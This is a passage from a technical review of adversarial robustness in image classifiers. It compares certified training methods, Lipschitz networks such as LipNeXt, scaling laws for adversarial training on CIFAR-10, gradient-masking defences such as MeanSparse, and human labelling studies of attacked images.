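| 2/255 | PGD | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | for proofs | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | for proofs | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.5% |

Verifying the PGD-trained networks was so slow that their certified figures cover only the first 500 test images.

At 8/255, the PGD-trained network kept 41.6% accuracy under attack, 6.1 points more than the 35.5% certified for the network trained for proofs. Of that gap, 4.8 points arise because AutoAttack fools the network trained for proofs more often, leaving it with 36.8% accuracy. The other 1.3 points are images on which the attack failed but the verifier found no proof within ten minutes, so undiscovered adversarial examples can lower the 36.8% by at most 1.3 points. At 2/255, undecided images account for more of the gap (6.1 points) than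 the difference in accuracy under attack (2.6 points).

Wang and colleagues' network kept 53.3% accuracy under attack at 8/255, another 11.7 points above De Palma's PGD-trained network. That part of the gap comes from using a network small enough for a verifier to handle and from differences in training, rather than from the proofs themselves. The largest loss from training for proofs is in clean accuracy, which falls by 23 points at 8/255.

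These results don't show how robust the PGD-trained networks are. At 8/255, accuracy under attack is 41.6% and provable accuracy is zero, so true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two. Undiscovered adversarial examples for the PGD-trained network could explain much or all of the 6.1-point gap. Attacked and provable accuracy agree closely on the easily verified network, which is mildly reassuring about AutoAttack, but that network may also be easier to attack effectively.

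### Why proofs fail on PGD-trained networks

Interval bounds are loose because they ignore cancellation. Suppose a network has one input, one hidden layer of 100 units and one output, every weight is randomly 1 or −1, and every ReLU stays on throughout the perturbation set. A change of ε in the input reaches the output along 100 paths. Most of the effects cancel, so the output typically moves by about 10ε, but interval bounds add up their sizes and give 100ε. Each further hidden layer of 100 units makes this tenfold overestimate another ten times larger.

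Linear relaxations are exact for this example. They have difficulty with units that may switch on or off, and PGD training does nothing to limit the number of these units. Melis and colleagues gave a leading verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image on their PGD-trained networks, and it failed to prove robustness on any of the first ten images for any network.

### Training on a bound

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by replacing the attack in the training loop with a bound:

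1. Compute interval bounds through the network for every image in the batch.
2. Combine the lowest possible score of the right label with the highest possible score of every other label.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss for this combination. No permitted attack can cause a larger loss.
4. Change the parameters to reduce it.

Suppose the right label's score lies between 1 and 4 and the only wrong label's score lies between 0 and 2. In the worst combination, the right label scores 1 and the wrong label scores 2, which gives a loss of 1.31. If the best attack found leaves the right label ahead by 1, its loss is 0.31. The true worst loss is between 0.31 and 1.31. PGD training reduces the lower value, while certified training reduces the upper one.

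At the start of training the bounds are far too wide to be useful, so trainers begin with a radius of zero and raise it slowly. At 8/255, De Palma spent 80 of 260 passes through the data on this gradual increase.

A network can have narrow bounds only if the effects of its weights rarely cancel, which rules out many weights that an accurate network might use. In 2021, training on interval bounds alone gave a certified accuracy of 35.0% at 8/255 but a clean accuracy of only 48.9%.

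### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

Linear relaxations have done worse here in most comparisons, even though they overestimate less. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

A common rule for bounding a ReLU unit from below uses a line of slope 0 if the unit's input range extends further below zero than above it, and a line of slope 1 otherwise. When the range changes from (−1, 0.99) to (−1, 1.01), the line's value at the lower end jumps from 0 to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in the loss that the gradient does not predict. Interval bounds do not jump in this way, although their slope can change abruptly.

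The disadvantage of tighter bounds seems to depend on the perturbation radius, at least for CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and a linear relaxation for the final scores. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned this and several other methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 56.0% for intervals alone, and its clean accuracy was also higher. At 8/255, intervals alone did better, with 35.4% compared with 34.4%. The best settings fit this pattern, since training had to end almost entirely on plain intervals at 8/255 but worked better at 2/255 when it kept more of the relaxation.

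### Mixing an attack with a bound

Most recent methods combine the two kinds of loss. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimises

α × (loss from the bound) + (1 − α) × (loss from the attack).

With α = 0.5, the example above has a loss of 0.81. SABR, another method, computes interval bounds only for a small box around the adversarial example that PGD finds. Neither method's loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust on the training images. The final guarantee doesn't depend on these losses, because a verifier checks the trained network separately over the whole perturbation set.

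At small radii, a very small weight on the bound is enough. De Palma set this weight, α, to 0.004 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and to 0.5 at 8/255. In results collected by Melis and colleagues, MTL-IBP improved on plain interval training at 2/255 by 8 points of certified accuracy and 11 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255 it gained about 6 points of clean accuracy and almost no certified accuracy.

### Learning from a robust teacher

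Two methods from 2026 use a PGD-trained network as a teacher for the network to be certified. The idea is that the teacher has learned a better representation of the images, even though no verifier can prove anything about it.

De Palma penalises differences between the student's features (the activations just before its last layer) and the teacher's. At 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point and certified accuracy hardly changed. The teacher has to be robust, because ordinary networks made worse teachers.

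Melis and colleagues instead train the student to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one, and add an interval loss. The student therefore has a definite target, such as 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps pushing the right label's score further ahead without limit. When they ran their method and De Palma's with the same teachers and software, theirs had a certified accuracy 3.5 points higher on average and a clean accuracy 1.7 points lower.

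That comparison is less decisive because De Palma's method reached only 59.8% certified accuracy at 2/255 in Melis and colleagues' rerun, compared with 64.6% in the original paper. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might reduce the difference. On each paper's own best figures, they lead by 0.5 points at 2/255 and 0.3 points at 8/255.

### How much of the progress is tuning

Kaulen and colleagues argue that much of the field's apparent progress comes from comparing methods at single, unevenly tuned settings. Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so researchers can report the one setting that compares well with rival methods. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 automated trials for each method on each benchmark to examine the full range of trade-offs. The table compares some of their results with those of the two teacher-based methods. Each cell gives clean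 accuracy, then certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone, retuned | 69.2%, 56.0% | 51.0%, 35.4% | 32.1%, 21.6% |
| SABR, retuned | 82.0%, 64.1% | 54.9%, 35.0% | 40.6%, 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9%, 64.5% | 54.2%, 35.3% | 39.8%, 30.7% |
| De Palma | 81.6%, 64.6% | 55.1%, 35.5% | 43.8%, 27.9% |
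| Melis and colleagues | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% | 40.1%, 28.2% |

On TinyImageNet, a carefully tuned older method reached a higher certified accuracy than either teacher. On CIFAR-10, the best methods are within about one percentage point of each other. Kaulen and colleagues count only differences above 0.5 points as significant, because changing the random seed used in training can shift a method's results by that much.

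They also object to the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. De Palma does this, and they did too, to keep their results comparable. When they used separate validation images at 2/255, every method's trade-offs got worse. Published certified accuracies are therefore somewhat too high as estimates for new images, although each individual certificate is still valid.

Progress at a perturbation size of 8/255 has reportedly stalled. Certified accuracy for ReLU networks rose from 35.0% in 2021 to 35.8% in 2026, though clean accuracy improved by several points.

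### LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks, which need no search for a proof, have mostly been small, partly because keeping their weight matrices orthogonal takes a lot of computation. An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, and earlier designs avoided this with computationally intensive constructions.

In LipNeXt, released in January 2026, Hu and colleagues make each update a small rotation, which keeps the matrix orthogonal. They approximate the rotation using the first few terms of a series, so after each pass through the data they replace every matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. Each block combines information from neighbouring pixels without convolutions by shifting a quarter of its channels (the numbers stored at each position) by one pixel, split equally between the four directions. Without these shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from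 85.0% to 62.2%. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet, with a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | |
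| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt gains up to 8% at radius 1. The gain is 8.2 percentage points, from 14.2% to 22.4%, over a network with about a fortieth of the parameters, and they compare LipNeXt with no other Lipschitz network at that radius. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a point, though BRONet was trained on generated images and LipNeXt was not. The larger achievement may be that a Lipschitz network this big can train about as fast as its smaller predecessors.

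LipNeXt's certificates are for ℓ2 changes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers all ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.95/255, so LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at that ℓ2 radius nearly applies to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Networks trained for ℓ∞ changes reach 65.1% at 2/255.

### What certifiable networks can represent

For interval bounds and a finite set of images, a short construction rules out one possible explanation for the gap, that methods of proof work only on networks too simple to classify photographs well.

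If training images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart in ℓ∞, a ReLU network can reach 100% certified accuracy on the training set. For each training image, the network uses two ReLU units per pixel value to add up how far the input's values lie outside the range of ±ε around that image's values. The sum is zero everywhere in the ε-ball around the image. In the ε-ball around any image with another label, at least one value lies outside the range by some minimum amount. Interval bounds prove both facts without any loss. Another ReLU unit turns the sum into a vote, which is 1 when the sum is zero and 0 when it is at least the minimum, and the network adds up the votes for each label. Everywhere in a training image's ε-ball, the correct label therefore gets at least one vote and the other labels get none.

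CIFAR-10 meets the condition at 8/255, because Yang and colleagues found that training images with different labels are at least 0.21 apart. The network memorises its training set and would be useless on new images. But interval bounds evidently do not prevent a network from being both accurate and certifiable on the 50,000 training images, so the difficulty is in learning one that also works on new images.

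Lipschitz networks for ℓ∞ face a barrier, which appears in the task of detecting whether any of d binary inputs is 1. The largest input minus 1/2 is an ideal score for this task, with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a certified radius of 1/2 around every case.

Now suppose that the network uses ordinary layers, with the absolute weights into each unit adding up to at most 1 and activations that never increase distances. Its Lipschitz constant is then at most 1. If each of the d inputs is switched from 0 to 1 in turn while the others stay at 0, the sizes of the resulting changes in any first-layer unit add up to at most 1, because its absolute weights do. The same limit holds in every later layer, because each unit combines the changes from the layer before using absolute weights that also add up to at most 1. At least one of the d switches therefore changes the output by no more than 1/d. The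 score has to change sign over that switch, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2d) on one side of it. With 3,072 inputs, that is 1/6,144 instead of 1/2.

SortNet, introduced in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), avoids the barrier by sorting the values inside each layer, which gives it the maximum directly. The paper studies Lipschitz networks through on/off tasks of this kind. A ReLU network with interval bounds does not face this barrier, because it can discard every value below one half and add up the rest at full weight.

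Linear relaxations can also give loose bounds. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1, but intervals give an upper bound of 2 and a linear relaxation gives 1.5. Treating the ReLU's two cases separately gives exactly 1. De Palma cites work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more than those trained with intervals, if the training problem can be solved.

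### What would show the gap to be temporary or permanent

The most direct test would be to train certifiable networks with the same size and data as the best adversarially trained ones. If certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 42% to near the best measured accuracy, the gap would have been due to size and method. There is some evidence for this in ℓ2, where LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 81.7% with generated images and twice as many parameters.

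A verifier that could determine whether adversarial examples exist for most test images on an existing PGD-trained network would be just as informative. If it proved the network robust on most of the images that survive attacks, the gap would have been due mainly to missing proofs. If it instead found adversarial examples for those images, the gap would close because measured accuracy would fall.

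To show that the gap is permanent, someone would have to prove that any network with quickly checkable proofs must be less accurate on data like photographs. No such theorem exists for the methods described here. If certified accuracy stopped improving as networks grew, that would be weaker evidence, because the training method could be the cause. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at 8/255, and five years of results near 35% are consistent with this. But SortNet reaches 41.8% on the same task, so 35% cannot be the limit on certified accuracy in general.

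## Whether more scale and data would close the gap, and at what cost

The best measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, rose from 44% in 2017 to 74% in 2024. The table shows how the record changed, based on the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. Robust accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy under any attack known to the leaderboard's organisers. In a name like WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

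| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | 87.1% | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) |
| 2019 | 53.1% | 84.9% | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | WideResNet-70-16 | larger network, with extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | WideResNet-70-16 | new ways of altering the training images |
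| 2023 | 70.7% | 93.3% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million images from a diffusion model |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | modified WideResNet-70-16 | network design |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated images |

Data made the largest difference. The network that set the 2020 record reached only 57.1% when trained without extra photographs, almost nine points less. With the extra photographs, a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.8%, so the larger network accounted for about three points. This fits what Schmidt and colleagues suspect, that 50,000 images are too few for robust training.

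Later work replaced the extra photographs with generated images, whose quality matters as well as their number. In 2021 a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million generated images reached 66.1% robust accuracy. In 2023 the same design reached 70.7% with 50 million images from a better generator, though other training details had also changed.

### The 75% entry

*VanillaBench*, a July survey (Bunzel, 2026), gives a higher figure, listing a network called MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is the 2024 record network with an extra step added after training. For each internal feature, the step replaces values close to the feature's average with the average itself. If the average is 2.0 and the cut-off is 0.1, then 1.95 and 2.08 both become 2.0, while 2.15 is unchanged. The idea is that these small variations contribute little to ordinary accuracy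 but help an attacker.

The step is flat around the average, so the gradient there is zero, the same problem thermometer encoding had. Testers therefore reran AutoAttack's two PGD attacks, using a smooth approximation of the step to compute gradients. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%. The table shows the same pattern for three other networks, including one from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The neural ODE block in the last row computes its output by solving a differential equation.

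| Addition to an existing network | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (2024 record network) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (2023 record network) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

None of these gains survived. RobustBench ranks networks by the lower result, so the unmodified 2024 network comes first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

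Other recent results are lower. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists a vision transformer that reached 71.3% after training on 50 million generated images, almost the same as the best convolutional network trained on the same number. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that rescales a network's activations. On a small network, the module raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 3 points (from 44.3% to 47.3%) under AutoAttack.

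### A scaling law for robust training

The 2024 record came from an attempt to predict what scale can achieve. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks for CIFAR-10, using more than 200 combinations of network and dataset. The networks had 6 to 316 million parameters, and the datasets had 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings that differed widely in quality.

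They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two sets match. For a network with N parameters, trained on D images with an FID of f, their main formula for the loss on test images is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + f)^−0.28/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + f)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends only on the quality of the images, so it remains however large the network and dataset become. (The loss is the TRADES loss.) A second fit converts loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

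accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

The record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, including repeats from a pool of 300 million. With the best generator's FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. The formula predicts 73.7% accuracy, or about 72.7% under AutoAttack, which usually gives a result about a point lower. The measured AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%. This is a fair test of the formula because the run used five times as much data as any run used to fit it. Bartoldson and colleagues also mixed in some real CIFAR-10 images, which may explain why the accuracy was slightly higher than predicted.

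Most of the remaining loss comes from the third term, which scale cannot reduce. The table shows the formula's results for larger runs, with computation measured in arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Computation | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 1.4 × 10^21 | 74% |
| Ten times the parameters and images | 1.4 × 10^23 | 78% |
| A hundred times the parameters and images | 1.4 × 10^25 | 80% |
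| No limit on either, same image quality | unlimited | 84% |
| No limit on either, perfect images | unlimited | 90% |

The first step up, in the second row, is feasible. Training a language model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 operations, and this step would take about as much computation as three or four such models. But that is a hundred times the computation of the record run, and it would add four points on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels.

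Getting close to the 90% ceiling would take about 10^30 operations, even with perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate this would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. The network would have a few trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of images, according to their formula. Part of the computation comes from running ten PGD steps per image, so each update takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

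The ceiling is much less certain than the predictions for slightly larger runs. It depends on extending fitted curves a long way, because no generator produces perfect images and no network has come near 90%. Another formula that fitted the same experiments well has a final term of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. The experiments also covered only one family of networks and one training recipe.

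Better methods can improve robustness without more computation. According to the scaling law, the 2023 network that reached 70.7% was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more images, and it reached 71.6%. They conclude that real progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better network designs, because scaling up current ones is impractical.

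Developers can also spend more computation when a model answers instead of when it trains. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this with attacks on models that take both images and text. The extra computation helped substantially, but the paper hypothesizes that it does so only if training has taught the model to apply its security rules to unfamiliar inputs. The paper also cites evidence that longer reasoning can increase the risk when attackers can see the reasoning or when the model acts on its own.

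### People on the same images

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, marked each answer as high or low confidence, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

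On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% lower than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If people also labelled correctly all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had, for example, made a horse look like a dog. The rest were too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

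On this evidence, a perfect score is the wrong target, as it is for MNIST at ε = 0.3. A network that scored far above 90% could still be labelling pictures "horse" when people see them as dogs. Even so, the benchmark is not close to solved, because the network is about 17 points behind people whether or not the invalid images are counted.

Three people from one laboratory are enough to show that a change of 8/255 can alter what some CIFAR-10 pictures show, which Tramèr and colleagues had been able to document only for larger changes. They are not enough to establish how often it happens. The 727 images are about 7% of the test set, and a different rule for counting votes would give a different number. The estimate could also be wrong in either direction:

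- It may be too high because the pictures were unusually hard. The network's clean accuracy of 93.68% implies that it had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 before any attack.
- It may be too low because AutoAttack was trying to fool the network, not people. An attacker who set out to change what people see might succeed on many of the other 7,371 images.

The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is therefore weak evidence that invalid images explain the ceiling. Removing these images would not fix the benchmark permanently, because an attack on a different network produces different images, and someone would have to repeat the labelling for each new record-setting network.

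### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but seldom include the accuracy the same network would achieve with ordinary training. Bunzel compared the two for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table shows the gaps in percentage points of clean accuracy, and its last column compares the ten most robust models with the best ordinary model of any design.

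| Benchmark | Models | Mean gap, same or similar architecture | Mean gap, same architecture only | Mean gap of the top ten to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used the figure for a related architecture instead. This substitution matters most on CIFAR-100. The ordinary and robust networks also often had different training data and settings, so the gaps reflect more than the effect of adversarial training.

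On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network lost about eight points of accuracy on unaltered images, and that loss has since shrunk even as robustness has risen. The 2024 record network has 93.7% accuracy, while ordinary WideResNets reach about 95% to 96%. More data and larger networks have thus improved both accuracy and robustness, and the trade-off described by the theorems does not yet seem to be what limits networks on this dataset. The remaining loss can still be large in practice. The best ordinary model is wrong on 0.5% of unaltered images and the record network on 6.3%, nearly thirteen times as many.

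Robustness on ImageNet is further behind, although the usual test there allows changes only half as large. Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters and one of the strongest networks, has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. The best ordinary model reaches 91.0% without an attack. One robust ImageNet model had clean accuracy 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, but Bunzel's figures for the ordinary models come from an older training recipe, and later recipes give better results.

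### Robust networks and human categories

If robust training made networks classify images as people do, a rising robustness score would also suggest better behaviour outside the norm ball. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether it does in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They gave two robust ImageNet classifiers different target labels, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until each classifier assigned its own label with high confidence. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

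The four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is what guessing would give. Their average had to be about 50%, because each image was made using two classifiers that disagree about it, so one of them must agree with whatever a person chooses. The narrow range is more informative, because it shows that no classifier did much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculate that a classifier whose categories matched people's would have agreed with them about 86% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at about the same rate.

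Their test of 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, avoids this problem. On average, these networks agreed with a participant on 67.3% of images, while two participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. Networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with participants more often, although a weak relationship would be hard to detect with only 17 networks.

These images were chosen to make robust networks disagree with one another, so the 14-point difference probably overstates how often such networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs. The images are also outside the small norm balls around photographs that adversarial training covers, so the results do not contradict the networks' robustness scores. Some attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' network misled people in the same way they misled the network, which suggests that robust networks share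 some of the features people use. But a network with "human-level" accuracy inside the norm balls could still categorise other images very differently from people.

### Whether the trend supports "within reach"

Robust optimisation has improved far more than its critics could have assumed in 2018, with no change to the basic method. Minimising worst-case loss with more images and larger networks added about 30 points. Plain adversarial training still holds the record after years of attempts to improve on it by adding components.

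The trend does not suggest that current methods will close the gap with more computation. Robust accuracy rose by 22 percentage points from 2017 to 2020 and by 8 from 2020 to 2024, and the record then stood for at least two years. On the field's most studied task, an attacker limited to one small set of perturbations can still fool the best network on about a quarter of the test images. Matching human accuracy on this benchmark will probably take a better training method or much better training images.

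Training a network with ten times the parameters and images of the record network would test that judgement. The scaling law predicts that it would reach about 78% accuracy under PGD, or 77% under AutoAttack. A result well above that, after adaptive attacks, would show that the law's predictions are too low. So would a new method that reached 80% with the computation of the 2024 run. Similar experiments on ImageNet would show whether the plateau is specific to tiny pictures, whose low resolution makes it easier for a small change to alter what they show.

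Measuring the human ceiling, the accuracy people reach on attacked images, needs a larger study with hundreds of people from outside the field. They would label attacked versions of the whole test set, including images the network got right, using attacks from several different networks. If people still scored about 90%, researchers would have a defensible target for the benchmark, whereas a score of 98% would mean that people could correctly label most of the images that networks still get wrong.
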